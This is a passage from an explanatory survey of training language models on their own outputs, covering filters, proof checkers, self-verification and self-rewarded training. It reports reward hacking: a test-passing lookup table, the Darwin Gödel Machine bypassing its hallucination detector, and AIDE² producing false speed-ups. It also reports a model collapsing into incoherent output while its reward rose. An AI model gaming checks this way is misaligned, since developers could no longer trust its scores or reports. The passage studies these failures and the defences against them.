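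NVIDIA trained Nemotron 3 Nano on a wider range of tasks. The reinforcement learning set has 93,244 items in seven groups, including competition mathematics, multiple-choice science, programming problems with up to 50 tests each, and requests for output in a specified data format. *Nemotron 3 Nano* (2025) reports that, in every domain NVIDIA evaluated, the model matched or exceeded one with much more supervised fine-tuning, even after a fairly short run of reinforcement learning. Six months later, the reinforcement learning stage in *Nemotron 3 Ultra* also covered chat, safety and office work, where an answer key is harder to write.

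A filter can also check how a model got its answer. *Zephyrus-R1* (2026) describes agents that answer weather questions by writing code and calling tools. The filter kept an attempt only if the answer earned full credit and the server had recorded a call to the tool the question required. An agent that guessed the temperature correctly without looking it up would fail. A 4-billion-parameter model passed 31.7% of the time and a 27-billion-parameter model passed 55.0% of the time, over roughly 5,700 attempts each. The researchers then kept at most two attempts per question, which stops easy questions from filling the training set.

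*Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning* (2026) reports a similar filter for questions about video. The filter kept attempts that matched the reference answer and whose tools ran successfully, leaving 14,169 examples. Training that included them raised the average over 20 tests of spatial reasoning and video understanding from 50.5 to 54.8. This was distillation, because a stronger model, Kimi K2.6, wrote the attempts. The baseline had no comparable training, so the gain shows that the data were useful but doesn't isolate the effect of the filter.

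### Checking proofs

A proof checker examines every step, so a proof cannot pass because of a lucky guess at the last line or because two mistakes cancel out, as they did in output B. In Lean, a widely used system, a proof is a sequence of instructions called tactics, each of which changes what remains to be proved. *Automating Formal Verification with Reinforcement Learning and Recursive Inference* (2026) explains that the checker accepts a proof once it passes a check for logical consistency and nothing remains to prove. The checker needs no answer key, so it can judge a proof of a problem nobody has solved before.

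A proof checker does not verify that a formal statement means what its author intended. Goldbach's conjecture holds that every even number above 2 is the sum of two primes. If someone translating it into Lean writes "odd numbers" instead of "primes", a model can find a valid proof in a few lines, and the checker will accept it. The proof would be correct but would have no bearing on Goldbach's conjecture. A developer who has a model translate thousands of statements for training has to check the translations some other way.

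GPT-f was an early language model trained on machine-checked proofs. At each point in a proof, it proposed next tactics, and a search procedure tried the most likely ones first. The researchers then retrained it on the proofs that the search found and the checker verified, and repeated the process. GPT-f proved about 57% of statements on a benchmark from set.mm, a large library of formal mathematics, compared with 21% for the best earlier system. Retraining accounts for only part of the difference, because the comparison is with a different system.

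Later provers use the same methods with larger models. The first DeepSeek-Prover trained a 7-billion-parameter model on synthetic Lean proofs, and its successor used the checker's results as rewards for reinforcement learning. Lean-STaR had the model write an informal thought before each tactic, and kept a thought for training only if the proof was valid. Lean checks only the tactics, so a confused thought can accompany a valid step, and training then makes both more likely.

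### Acting in a simulator

A simulator checks whether an action has the intended effect in the simulated world. Whether it would have that effect in the real world depends on what the simulator includes. If a simulation of the alloy omits impurities at the boundaries between crystals, it will reject a correct explanation that depends on them. It may also accept a wrong explanation that fits its simplified physics. Yang and colleagues list such environment errors among the main risks of training on generated experience.

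Some simulators are language models. For *Nemotron 3 Super* (2026), NVIDIA generated 279,116 customer-service conversations in which models played the customer, the agent and the tools, and another model judged whether the agent had succeeded. No real customer or booking system was involved. Such a judge can be useful, but it only has access to facts that language models already have.

A model's skills can also depend on the environment in which it practised them. In *Nemotron 3.5 Super and Lightning*, one version of the model solved 71.3% of a set of software problems using OpenHands, a program that connects a model to files and commands, but only 48.4% using Codex, a similar program. Some of the gap may come from the programs themselves. After NVIDIA gave the model more varied software data before fine-tuning, its score with Codex rose to 61.8%, while its score with OpenHands barely changed.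 A developer who tested only with OpenHands would have missed both the model's weakness with Codex and the later improvement.

### Starting from the answer

A developer can also start with an answer and derive the question from it, instead of checking an answer afterwards. To teach web search, NVIDIA took random walks of four to eight steps through Wikidata, a public database of linked facts. A short walk might go from a film to its director, then to the director's birthplace, then to a university in that city. The last item becomes the answer, and a model turns the chain into a question. A rewrite then hides the names in the middle of the chain, so the solver has to work them out.

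A program writes questions about long collections of records by filling in a template, and it computes each answer with a database query. STaR's arithmetic problems were just as easy to make, because a computer can add any two random numbers.

The answer is right by construction, provided that the underlying facts are right and the question's wording preserves them. Wikidata contains errors, and any of them could become a certified answer. The wording is a bigger risk. If the city has two universities, the question has two correct answers, and one of them will be marked wrong. Hiding the intermediate names makes such ambiguity harder to notice.

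This method can produce an enormous number of new questions, but every answer is already in the database or follows from a known calculation. It can teach a model to combine facts in new ways, but the developer cannot use it to verify a new explanation for the alloy without already having that explanation.

### Putting wrong outputs to use

All these filters discard outputs that still contain information. The most common way to use a wrong output is as a negative example, which training makes less probable. DeepSeek-AI's formula weights each output by how it compares with the other outputs for the same problem. If one output in 16 is correct, it gets a weight of +3.87 and each wrong one gets −0.26. If 15 are correct, the single wrong output gets −3.87. Training therefore penalizes a wrong output most when the model usually solves the problem.

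The model still learns nothing from groups of outputs that are all wrong or all right. *Reasoning Arena* (2026) points out that all-wrong groups are common early in training and all-right groups are common later. Developers pay to generate these outputs and then discard them. The paper proposes a tournament that compares the reasoning in outputs with equal scores.

In NVIDIA's large experiment comparing reinforcement learning with heavy fine-tuning, reinforcement learning counted wrong answers against the model. The result favours using wrong answers this way, but reinforcement learning also drew fresh outputs as the model changed, so negative examples may explain only part of the gain. Training does need to treat wrong answers as negative. When Zhou and colleagues added failing programs as examples to imitate, the model went on to solve a narrower range of problems. A later section covers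 why negative examples should help at all.

Another option is to pair failed attempts with successful ones and train the model to prefer the successes, as Tayal and colleagues describe for a coding agent. NVIDIA also put failures in the prompt. Its set of 100,000 examples for programming graphics processors includes faulty programs, each with its error message and a corrected version. The model learns to repair the faulty program, which is now a valid part of the prompt.

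Relabelling keeps the output and changes the question. It only works when the reasoning is valid but answers a different question from the one in the prompt. Output D in the pens example gives 84 + 59 = 143, which is wrong because the teacher hands out 59 pens. A developer could rewrite the question so that the teacher buys 59 more pens, and keep D as a correct example. Relabelling cannot fix output C, because 84 − 59 is not 35 under any question.

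STaR's hint step uses a related form of relabeling. The model writes a rationale for a question after seeing the answer, and is then trained on that rationale as if it had seen only the question. On CommonsenseQA, this raised the score from 68.8% to 72.5%, close to the 73.0% of a fine-tuned GPT-3, a model about 30 times larger. In arithmetic, accuracy on two-digit sums rose from under 1% to 32% after one round. Without hints, the model generally had to master sums of one length before it made progress on the next. On school mathematics problems, hints added only 0.6 points.

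The hint step is dangerous because a model given the required answer can write a justification for it whether or not the answer is true. If the answer key contained a false textbook explanation for the alloy, the model would learn to justify that explanation.

### Right answers from bad reasoning

How often bad reasoning gets through depends on how easy the answer is to guess. Suppose a model reasons soundly on 40% of questions and guesses on the rest. (These figures are invented for illustration.)

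| Type of answer | Sound outputs kept | Lucky guesses kept | Guesses as a share of kept outputs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yes or no | 40% | 30% | 43% |
| Five options | 40% | 12% | 23% |
| A whole number from 1 to 1,000 | 40% | 0.06% | 0.15% |

Every kept output has the right answer, yet almost half of those in the first row are poor examples of reasoning. Zelikman and colleagues saw this problem in practice and name yes-or-no questions as a weak point of their method. Some rationales only restated the question, in the form "the answer must have a certain property, this option has it, so this option is correct."

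Replacing the hint step with more varied sampling at a higher temperature produced more correct answers, but more of them came from incorrect reasoning, and the resulting models did worse than those trained without hints at all. In arithmetic, the written working eventually became meaningless. More attempts per question can therefore lower the quality of the reasoning that passes the filter, even if every answer still matches the answer key.

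Filtering by answer can still improve reasoning on average. Twenty crowdworkers ranked rationales for questions that the model had answered correctly both before and after training, and were 30% more likely to rank the later rationales higher. These rankings are weak evidence that the rationales are sound, however. The workers also preferred the later rationales to ones written by people, and Zelikman and colleagues do not take this as evidence of human-level reasoning.

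### Passing the test without doing the task

Bad reasoning can pass a filter by accident, but training also makes any behaviour that passes more likely, including exploiting a flaw in the check. Reward hacking is raising the score without doing what the score was meant to measure. In the prime-number example, a program could pass every test by storing the seven expected results and looking them up, with no method for finding primes.

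Learned reward models, networks trained to predict what people prefer, are especially vulnerable to reward hacking. DeepSeek-AI therefore did not use them for reasoning tasks. It needed them for general requests in the final stage of training, but found that longer training on their scores could cause reward hacking, so it used those scores in only the last 400 of 1,700 steps. *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) avoided the problem by using only prompts that a program could check.

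Programs that check results also have flaws. The technology writer 卡皮巴拉在硅谷 (2026), in *AI是怎么“自己教自己”的？* (roughly, "How does AI teach itself?"), describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, which raised its score on a software benchmark from 20% to 50% by modifying its own code rather than its weights. But when the goal was to reduce hallucinations, it sometimes bypassed the mechanism that detected them.

The other loop, AIDE², from the company Weco, ran for eight days and 100 rounds and rejected about 90% of the proposed changes. When the task was to make programs run faster, an early version produced many false speed-ups. Weco did not let the agent see the score that determined which versions survived, and gave every evaluation the same computing budget. According to the article, such measures work better than instructions not to cheat. But the AIDE² results come from Weco itself and still lack adequate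 independent replication.

A hidden test helps only if it covers cases that the visible tests miss. It also becomes less reliable as developers keep using it to select versions. If the hidden score decides which version is kept in each of 100 rounds, selection favours whatever raises that score, including behaviour that benefits from flaws in the test that no agent set out to exploit. A developer needs another set of tests, never used for selection, to check whether the hidden score still measures the task.

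### How filtering narrows a model

Even a perfect check can reduce breadth. Researchers measure this with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k outputs for a problem is correct. Take ten problems and two invented models:

| | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Success per attempt on problems 1 to 7 | 10% | 90% |
| Success per attempt on problems 8 to 10 | 10% | 0% |
| Average pass@1 | 10% | 63% |
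| Average pass@64 | 99.9% | 70% |

The trained model is much better than the original for someone who asks once, but worse for someone who can generate 64 outputs and check them all.

Yue and colleagues found this pattern in real models in 2025. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) recounts that the trained model did better than the base model at small k, but the base model overtook it as k increased. On this reading, reinforcement learning mostly makes a model more reliable at finding solutions it could already find, and the model loses some of the rarer ones.

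*Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) disputes part of this. It finds that, among problems the base model failed in all 256 attempts, a meaningful share became solvable early in training. An even larger number of previously solvable problems became unsolvable. Pass@1 largely levelled off after the first few passes through the data, but further training lowered pass@k at high k. So the model may gain new abilities early and then lose breadth because training continues too long.

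Chance makes both results hard to interpret. A problem that the base model solves once in 1,000 attempts has a 77% chance of going unsolved in 256 attempts, so the base model may already have had some of the "new" abilities. Answers to the American Invitational Mathematics Examination are whole numbers from 0 to 999, so 256 random guesses would include the right one about 23% of the time. Some of the problems the base model solves at high k may therefore be lucky guesses. A proof checker would rule these out, because a guessed answer cannot pass without a valid proof.

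Counts of solved problems also don't show where the loss occurs. *Locked at the Entrance, Open Inside* (2026) distinguishes a model that no longer begins a certain kind of solution from one that begins it but can't finish. The distinction matters for recovery because the first model might finish the solution if a prompt supplied the first step.

One cause of the narrowing is the same kind of sampling accident that removed the fact from the 1,000 documents. If 5% of a model's outputs for a problem use an unusual but correct method, there is a 44% chance that none of 16 outputs will use it. When that happens, the training update rewards only the common methods. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity in Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards via Adaptive Replay* (2026) argues that such accidents accumulate over many updates, until a few methods dominate.

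### Filters that keep variety

The overtraining result suggests stopping training earlier, which has little downside if first-attempt accuracy has already levelled off. *Preserving Reasoning Diversity* proposes saving varied correct solutions from the base model and reintroducing some of them during training. On six mathematics benchmarks and two model sizes, this balanced accuracy and variety better than the other methods tested.

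Developers can also change how they reward outputs. Some add a bonus for outputs that differ from the others. Max@k gives a group of outputs the score of its best member, so once one output is correct, the rest can differ from it without lowering the group's score. *Understanding Evolution Strategies for LLM Reasoning* (2026) replaces the usual update with evolution strategies, which make many slightly altered copies of a model and move its weights towards the copies that score well. The paper reports that this covers a broader range of solutions than DeepSeek-AI's method.

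Smaller choices in a filter can also reduce variety. NVIDIA checked its programs for graphics processors for correctness, then kept only the fastest correct one for each task. That makes sense for speed, but it discards every slower program that used a different approach. *Zephyrus-R1* prefers attempts with fewer turns and shorter responses, which could have a similar effect. If a filter keeps two attempts, a developer who wants variety could choose a second that differs from the first.

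Without the outside check, a model could earn a reward for variety by making new mistakes, since there are far more ways to be wrong than right. Replay avoids this by reusing only correct solutions, but it can only restore methods that the base model already used. A new method has to appear in an output and pass the check before replay can preserve it.

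## Can a model tell which of its own outputs are correct?

No answer key, test suite or proof checker can verify an explanation of why an alloy cracks in the cold. A developer who wants to train on a model's explanations could use the same model to judge which ones are correct. This is self-verification, and it assumes that a model identifies correct outputs more reliably than it produces them. Researchers call this difference in reliability the generation-verification gap.

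### Measuring the gap

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, define the gap for questions with one right answer, such as "What is the capital of France?" Let g be the chance that the model produces the right answer. The model then judges its own answer, and accepts a right one with probability φ and a wrong one with probability ψ, the same two rates that describe any other filter. In this notation the gap is its accuracy as a judge minus its accuracy as a generator:

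Δ = gφ + (1 − g)(1 − ψ) − g

A model might answer 40% of questions correctly, and accept 80% of its right answers and 30% of its wrong ones. Its verdicts would then be right 74% of the time, so the gap between verdict accuracy and answer accuracy would be 34 points. If it kept only the answers it accepted, the share that is correct would rise from 40% to 64%.

But a large gap does not guarantee a useful filter. A model that is right 10% of the time and rejects all its answers would judge with 90% accuracy. The gap would be 80 points, but the filter would keep nothing. When users rather than the model propose the answers, Davidson and colleagues correct for this by subtracting the score of a judge that always gives the more common verdict. The same correction would reduce the 80-point gap to zero. A developer still needs to know φ and ψ separately, because they determine the filter's precision.

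### Why checking can be easier than producing

Davidson and colleagues distinguish factual, computational and aesthetic gaps between generating an answer and judging one. The factual gap resembles the difference between recalling a name and picking it from a list. To answer a question, a model has to produce the right sequence of tokens from its whole vocabulary, but to judge an answer, it only has to choose between "true" and "false". Judging loses some of this advantage when the wrong answer is plausible, since "London" is harder to reject as the capital of France than "Banana". The advantage disappears when a fact appeared too rarely in the training data for the model even to recognise it.

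The computational gap comes from problems whose solutions are hard to find but easy to check. Finding the factors of a long number can take enormous effort, but anyone can confirm them by multiplying. Computer scientists believe many problems have this property, although nobody has proved the general conjecture, P ≠ NP. Checking is no easier than solving when it repeats the same work. A model that gets 84 − 59 wrong has to do the same subtraction to find its mistake. To confirm that a route is the shortest, it may have to rule out all the others.

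A reader can recognise great prose without being able to write it, and language models can prefer a stronger model's writing to their own. But there is no objective measure of writing quality, so nobody can count how often these judgments are wrong.

None of these helps much in judging an explanation for the alloy, because the answer isn't in the model's training data, no short calculation can confirm it, and an elegant mechanism may be false.

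### Models recognise facts before they can recall them

Researchers rarely know how often a real fact appeared in a model's training data, so Davidson and colleagues invented 150 facts, such as that Hoibalbali cures a disease called Blue Striped Axzazari. They wrote 25 each in politics, medicine, religion, science, society and societal bias. They fine-tuned models on ten paraphrases of each fact, but not on questions. The models came from four families (Gemma 3, Qwen 3, Phi-4 and Llama 3.2) at two sizes, 3 to 4 billion and 11 to 14 billion parameters. The researchers then tested whether each model could name the cure, accept it when asked about it, and reject a false one.

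Every model learned to verify the facts before it could produce them. For a while, a model could judge whether answers were correct at well above chance, but almost never gave the right answer itself. This gap usually closed with more training, though it persisted throughout in the smallest Phi-4 model. Developers normally watch the training loss, but it fell steadily and didn't show when the gap opened or closed.

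The researchers next trained the models on unrelated facts. The models' ability to produce the invented facts collapsed, while their ability to recognise them declined more slowly and levelled off higher, especially in the larger models. A model may therefore still be useful for judging material it can no longer recall.

Davidson and colleagues then rewrote every training sentence to give a new answer and continued training. The models gave the new answer to open questions, but when asked to confirm a specific answer, they confirmed both the old one and the new one. The researchers call this a "multi-verse" state. The models had seen many sentences asserting the new answer but none denying the old one.

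This is a serious weakness in a model that filters its own data. Suppose an experiment refutes the accepted explanation for the alloy, and the developer trains the model on the new one. The model will now give the new explanation, so the update will appear to have worked in a quick test. But developers often add each round's data to the earlier data, and if the model rescreens the combined data, it may approve the old explanation wherever it appears. Training on explicit statements that the old explanation is false might prevent this, though Davidson and colleagues did not test it.

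They found a milder version of the problem in commercial models. When asked whether a song held a certain Billboard chart position in a given week, the models rejected a random top-ten song more often than the song that had held that position a week earlier or later.

The researchers also tested GPT-5.4 on basketball games from around 2013. It produced the right score half the time, accepted 80% of correct scores and rejected 88% of altered ones. If those rates held for its own answers, keeping only the answers it accepted would raise the correct share from 50% to 87%. The true figure is probably lower, because the researchers altered the scores themselves, and the model is likely to accept its own wrong scores more often than theirs.

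Longer reasoning did not solve the problem. It made GPT-5.4 more likely to accept both correct and incorrect statements, though it made Gemini 3 less biased towards acceptance. Smaller models distilled from larger ones retained the ability to accept true statements better than the ability to reject false ones. This makes them less useful as cheap judges, because when true statements are rare, a filter mainly needs to reject errors.

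### How size and task affect self-correction

In earlier experiments with several model families, one version of the gap grew steadily with pretraining compute. Larger models should therefore gain more from filtering their own output. Qi, Baby and colleagues tested this in *On the Generalization Gap in Self-Evolving Language Model Reasoning* (2026), using three sizes of Google's Gemma 3 on logic puzzles. In each puzzle, every person either always tells the truth or always lies, and the solver works out who is who from their statements.

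The model wrote eight solutions to each puzzle and judged each solution 16 times. The researchers then trained it on pairs of solutions to make accepted solutions more probable relative to rejected ones. In a second method, the model criticised and revised its solution over several turns, and each pair consisted of a solution it had rejected and the revision it then accepted. For comparison, they trained the model on pairs chosen with the answer key. The training puzzles had two or three people, and the test puzzles had up to eight.

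| Gemma 3 | Before training | Own verdicts | Own revisions | Answer key |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 billion parameters | 7.8% | 8.4% | 7.8% | 12.5% |
| 4 billion parameters | 31.0% | 40.7% | 42.2% | 46.6% |
| 12 billion parameters | 47.5% | 51.1% | 52.8% | 53.6% |

Revision started to help between 1 and 4 billion parameters, and at 12 billion it worked nearly as well as using the answer key. The column for the model's own verdicts shows only the best result from four acceptance thresholds, so it makes that method look better than it is. At the other three thresholds, the smallest model got worse.

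Revision needs a capable model because it can spoil right solutions as well as correct wrong ones. Out of 100 solutions by the 4-billion-parameter model, one round of revision corrected 27 wrong ones and spoiled 12 right ones. The smallest model spoiled about as many solutions as it corrected.

Model size alone does not determine the gain, though. Qwen2.5-7B, though larger than the middle Gemma model, rose only from 17.3% to 19.4% with either method, compared with 30.6% when it trained with the answer key. Qi and colleagues also saw much smaller gains when they trained on open-ended mathematics and science questions. They suspect that the judge could not distinguish plausible but flawed reasoning from sound reasoning on those questions, although the change of questions may also have contributed.

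The models behind these results were surprisingly weak judges. Qi and colleagues gave each model 50 correct and 50 incorrect puzzle solutions. The 1-billion-parameter model accepted 16 correct and 15 incorrect solutions, which is close to chance. The 4-billion-parameter model accepted 26 correct and 21 incorrect. On the easy puzzles, where about 62% of its solutions were right, those rates imply that about 67% of the solutions it accepted were right, compared with about 57% of those it rejected. Training on many pairs can apparently make use of even this small a difference. After one round of training, the 4-billion-parameter model accepted 31 correct solutions and only 9 incorrect ones, though this test used puzzles from its training set.

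Accuracy depended heavily on the task. The 4-billion-parameter model's verdicts were right 81% to 89% of the time on 60 competition mathematics questions, depending on the wording of the prompt, but only 53% to 60% of the time on 60 logic puzzles. For a 27-billion-parameter model, changing only the wording moved accuracy on the puzzles between 68% and 90%. Taking a majority of three verdicts never changed accuracy by more than about one question in 60, so the judge must have repeated most of its errors.

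Training on its own verdicts also did little to widen the range of puzzles the model could solve. After three rounds, the share of puzzles the 4-billion-parameter model solved on its first attempt rose from 31.0% to 44.1%, but the share it solved at least once in 32 attempts rose only from 78.0% to 78.8%. It had become more reliable on puzzles it could already sometimes solve. When the third round used the answer key instead of the model's own verdicts, first-attempt success reached 52.6%.

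### Teaching a model to judge its own work

If self-training is limited by how well a model judges its own outputs, a developer could train that judgment directly. *Learning to Self-Verify Makes Language Models Better Reasoners* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of using reinforcement learning on the same mathematics problems, using Qwen2.5 models of 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters. One version of a model earned rewards for solving problems, and the other earned them only for saying correctly whether its own solutions were right.

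The models trained only on judging became about as good at solving problems as those trained on solving them. Their average accuracy on six benchmarks was 21.7% against 20.2% for the smallest model, 29.5% against 28.5% for the middle one, and 38.4% against 38.9% for the largest. They also used fewer tokens, with the largest using about a quarter as many per problem.

Chen and colleagues think that a model trained to judge notices and corrects its mistakes while it is still working. To test this, they gave models partial solutions into which GPT-4.1 had inserted errors. The model trained to judge reached the right answer more often than the one trained to solve.

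Practice at solving problems did less for judging. The researchers asked each model to grade solutions written by another model:

| Qwen2.5 | Before training | Trained to solve | Trained to judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 billion parameters | 45.6% | 46.0% | 62.3% |
| 3 billion parameters | 59.8% | 55.2% | 65.7% |
| 7 billion parameters | 64.5% | 68.8% | 69.5% |

Learning to solve problems did not improve judging in the two smaller models, but at 7 billion parameters it helped almost as much as learning to judge. Chen and colleagues did not test larger models, so the lack of improvement may be limited to small ones.

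Both versions learned to judge from an outside check, since reference answers supplied the labels that marked each solution as right or wrong. Wu and Raghunathan (2026), in *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, identify the lack of a ready-made signal for training a model to catch its own errors as the central obstacle. They also describe loops of checking and revising in which the judge's scores rise while accuracy stays flat. For the alloy, a developer would have to train the judge on questions that already have answers and hope that the skill carries over.

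### Bias towards one's own outputs

Self-preference bias is a judge's tendency to rate its own output above an equally good output from another source. In a self-training loop, the model produces every output it judges. If the bias raised every score by the same amount, the model would accept more correct outputs and more incorrect ones, and the developer could compensate by raising the score required for acceptance.

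Leniency towards a model's own mistakes in particular would do more damage. A model that has learned that 7 × 12 is 74 will write output B in the pens example and find nothing wrong when it rereads it, because it still lacks the knowledge that would have prevented the error. Chen and colleagues' table cannot measure this, since the solutions in it came from another model. A direct test would give the judge equally difficult wrong answers, half of them its own and half from another model, and compare how many of each it accepted.

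A model does not always prefer its own work, as Davidson and colleagues' remark about stronger models shows. Another model is not always the better judge, either. For the news summaries described earlier, Llama-2 selected more useful training examples from its own output than Llama-3 selected from that same output.

A second model can catch some mistakes the first misses, but different models also share mistakes. Davidson and colleagues asked GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3 Flash for past closing values of the S&P 500 share index. Each model was right more than 90% of the time, yet they failed on the same questions over twice as often as they would by chance. On some of those questions both gave the same wrong answer, so a developer who kept every answer the two models agreed on would have trained on those errors.

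### Confidence, agreement and activations

Developers can also filter by confidence instead of asking for a single verdict. Qi and colleagues measured confidence as the share of 16 verdicts on a solution that were favourable. Raising the threshold for this share made the remaining labels more accurate but left fewer of them. With a threshold of 80%, the 12-billion-parameter model scored 47.5% both before and after training.

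A developer can instead read confidence from the probabilities that the model assigns to its own words, but these also reflect habits unrelated to truth. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* (2026) notes that in multiple-choice questions, for example, one must first remove the model's preference for certain option letters. It also cites an older finding that models trained on their own guesses become overconfident, since each round of training uses the previous round's guesses as if they were facts.

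Agreement across samples is another common signal. The developer asks the same question many times and keeps the most frequent answer, a procedure called majority vote. It would have caught the false birthdays, because three attempts gave three different dates. It fails when the model makes the same mistake each time. Consider two yes-or-no questions, one that a model gets right 60% of the time and one that it gets right 40% of the time:

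| Number of samples | Majority right on the first question | Majority right on the second question |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 60% | 40% |
| 5 | 68% | 32% |
| 25 | 85% | 15% |
| 101 | 98% | 2% |

Taking more samples makes the majority vote more likely to be correct on the first question, but more likely to settle on the wrong answer on the second. About 60% of the samples agree on each question, so the developer can't tell from the level of agreement whether the majority answer is correct. A widespread misconception can lead most samples to the same wrong answer because the training text repeats the error many times.

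Chen and colleagues took 32 samples per problem from a weak, 1.5-billion-parameter model before training it. The majority answer was wrong on 48% of the problems in MATH500, a set of competition problems, and on 86% of those in Minerva, another mathematics benchmark. An answer key made from these votes would have the same error rates. When the researchers let the model's verdicts on its own answers influence the vote, the error on Minerva rose to 89%. After they trained the model to judge answers, its verdicts made no difference on Minerva and reduced the error by 1.2 to 3.4 points on the three other benchmarks they tried.

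The model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, offer a signal that doesn't depend on what it writes. A developer collects the activations for statements already known to be true or false and trains a small classifier, called a probe, to tell the true statements from the false ones. The simplest probe computes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it into a probability that the statement is true. A probe can reveal information that the model's answers leave out, but somebody has to supply the labels, so it depends on outside information too. If the labelled statements are all textbook facts, the probe may learn to detect familiarity instead of truth, and would then reject a correct new explanation for the alloy.

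### Can self-verification alone prevent collapse?

Despite such error rates, a theorem supports self-verification. *Self-Verification Provably Prevents Model Collapse in Recursive Synthetic Training* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) first proves that error grows exponentially when models train repeatedly on generated data without enough real data. It then shows that, under certain conditions, models can prevent this collapse by filtering their outputs by their own confidence, even if no real data enter the loop and nobody outside checks the outputs.

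The result guarantees that the model won't get worse as the loop continues, but not that it will improve. The filter's scores come from the same weights as the outputs, so the filter can make better use of what the model has learned, but it adds no new observations of the world. In Nakamura and colleagues' experiment, a filter of this kind likewise kept the model's score from falling but did not raise it.

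Three of the same researchers later analysed a loop in which the model's confidence serves as a reward. Fu, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Why Self-Rewarding Works*, give each output y a reward of log π(y | x), so the more probable an output already is, the more training favours it. Their proof needs three assumptions:

- The family of models under study includes the ideal result of each update.
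- The model's most probable answer never falls below some minimum probability.
- That answer always leads its nearest rival by a fixed margin.

None of these requires the most probable answer to be correct. The definition of failure doesn't depend on correctness either, since an update fails on a prompt if the model gives its most probable answer a probability of one half or less.

The difficulty of the task depends on a number κ, the average of 1 divided by the probability of the favourite answer. If the model gives its favourite a probability of 0.5 on every prompt, κ is 2. For long answers κ can be huge. An answer of 100 tokens, each with a probability of 0.9, has a total probability of about 0.00003, which makes κ about 38,000. In the hardest cases, the failure rate after one round is at least roughly

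√(κ · log|Π| / n)

where n is the number of samples and |Π| is the number of models that training could produce. A hesitant model therefore needs a great many samples to benefit from a single round. Over repeated rounds, the effect of a poor start shrinks exponentially, which is the main result.

The alloy shows what this kind of success can mean. Suppose the model gives a false textbook mechanism a probability of 60% and the true one 40%. In the loop that the proof describes, an exact update raises each probability to a power greater than 1 and rescales them to add up to 100%. If the power is 2, the probabilities change as follows:

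| Round | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| False textbook mechanism | 60% | 69% | 84% | 96% | 99.8% |
| True mechanism | 40% | 31% | 16% | 4% | 0.2% |

The model has not failed by the proof's definition, because it now assigns almost all its probability to the answer that started as most probable. If the true mechanism had started at 60%, the same process would have removed the false one, because the outcome depends only on which answer starts with the higher probability.

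Yi and colleagues reach a different conclusion because they start from different assumptions. Their verifier is outside the training loop and keeps the same estimate in every round, and they assume this estimate is within a known distance of the truth. They also measure success by distance from the truth. A fixed estimate near the truth can pull a poor model closer to the truth. With self-verification, the verifier's estimate changes whenever the model changes, so nothing pulls the model towards the truth.

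The two results are therefore compatible. If a good model's most probable answers are mostly right, a developer may be able to rely on its confidence to keep it from deteriorating, but correcting the ones that are wrong requires information from outside the model.

Another remedy for collapse shows that a model's stability has little to do with whether its outputs are correct. *Temperature, Not Knowledge* describes ForTIFAI, a training method that ignores the tokens a model predicts with high confidence, which is almost the opposite of keeping confident outputs. Yet a model trained this way could train on 2.3 times as much synthetic data before collapsing.

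An outside verifier can also select the wrong data. *When Sample Selection Bias Precipitates Model Collapse* (Qiao, Du and colleagues, 2026) studies verifiers whose selections are biased because each has only a small, unrepresentative part of the real data, as happens when hospitals cannot pool their patients' records. A verifier with only one hospital's records could reject accurate synthetic records of a disease that the hospital rarely treats.

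## What happens when a model's own judgement becomes the training signal?

A developer can use a model's judgement once, to choose a training set, or repeatedly, as the reward in reinforcement learning, where it scores new outputs at each of hundreds or thousands of steps. A flaw in the judgement does far more damage when the judgement is the reward, because the model adapts to the flaw.

As an invented example, suppose one output in 1,000 contains a trick that the judge always accepts, while the judge accepts half of all other outputs. Keeping only the accepted outputs raises the trick's share of the training set to about 0.2%. If the next model reproduces that share and the developer repeats the process, the share roughly doubles each round at first. The trick appears in about half of the outputs after ten rounds and in 99.9% after 20. One step of reinforcement learning changes a model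 much less than one of these rounds, but training involves many more steps. In their survey of reasoning models, Yang and colleagues warn that feedback becomes easier to exploit as it depends less on independent evidence.

### Training on a majority vote

Shafayat, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Can Large Reasoning Models Self-Train?*, used the majority vote as a reward for mathematics. Each step of their method, Self-Rewarded Training, goes as follows:

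1. The current model writes 32 solutions to each of 16 problems.
2. For each problem, a program finds the most frequent final answer, ŷ, and treats it as correct.
3. Each solution y gets the reward r(y) = 1 if its answer is ŷ, and r(y) = 0 otherwise.
4. One reinforcement learning update changes the weights, and the next step starts from the changed model.

Earlier researchers fine-tuned models on majority answers for one or a few rounds. This method takes a new majority vote at every training step, so the same changing weights produce both the solutions and the labels.

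The researchers trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on three sets of problems and tested it on three competitions outside those sets. Whichever set the model trained on, its peak score was about double its score before training. With 12,000 problems from the MATH collection, or 919 from past American Invitational Mathematics Examinations (AIME), the peak matched the one from reinforcement learning with the true answers. With DAPO, a harder set of 17,398 problems, the peak was 75% of the score that training with the true answers eventually reached.

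On DAPO, accuracy peaked after 400 to 600 steps and then fell steeply, while training with true answers kept improving the model. At 16 problems per step, the model had trained on 6,400 to 9,600 problems by the peak. That is less than one pass through the set, so repeated practice on the same wrongly labelled problems can't explain the fall. Accuracy also collapsed on MATH when training went beyond two passes. A larger model, Qwen3-14B-Base, also collapsed on DAPO but stayed stable on MATH.

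The reward jumped just as accuracy fell, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was succeeding. The model's token probabilities also moved abruptly away from those of the original model. By step 1,200, the model wrote a string of incoherent tokens followed by the answer 1 for every problem.

### Why the vote stops tracking the truth

At the start of training, the most common answer is right more often than a single output, so the vote gives useful information about which answer is correct. But the reward is based on agreement, so it favours the most common answer whether or not it is right, as does the confidence reward that Fu and colleagues analysed.

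Suppose that half of the model's outputs on the pens question give the right answer, 25, while 30% give 35 and the rest are scattered. On another question, half give the same wrong answer and only 30% give the right one. Suppose also that each update doubles the odds of the leading answer, and that training on one question does not affect the other.

| Updates | 0 | 2 | 4 | 8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
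| Share of outputs matching the vote, either question | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
| Right answers to the pens question | 50% | 80% | 94% | 99.6% |
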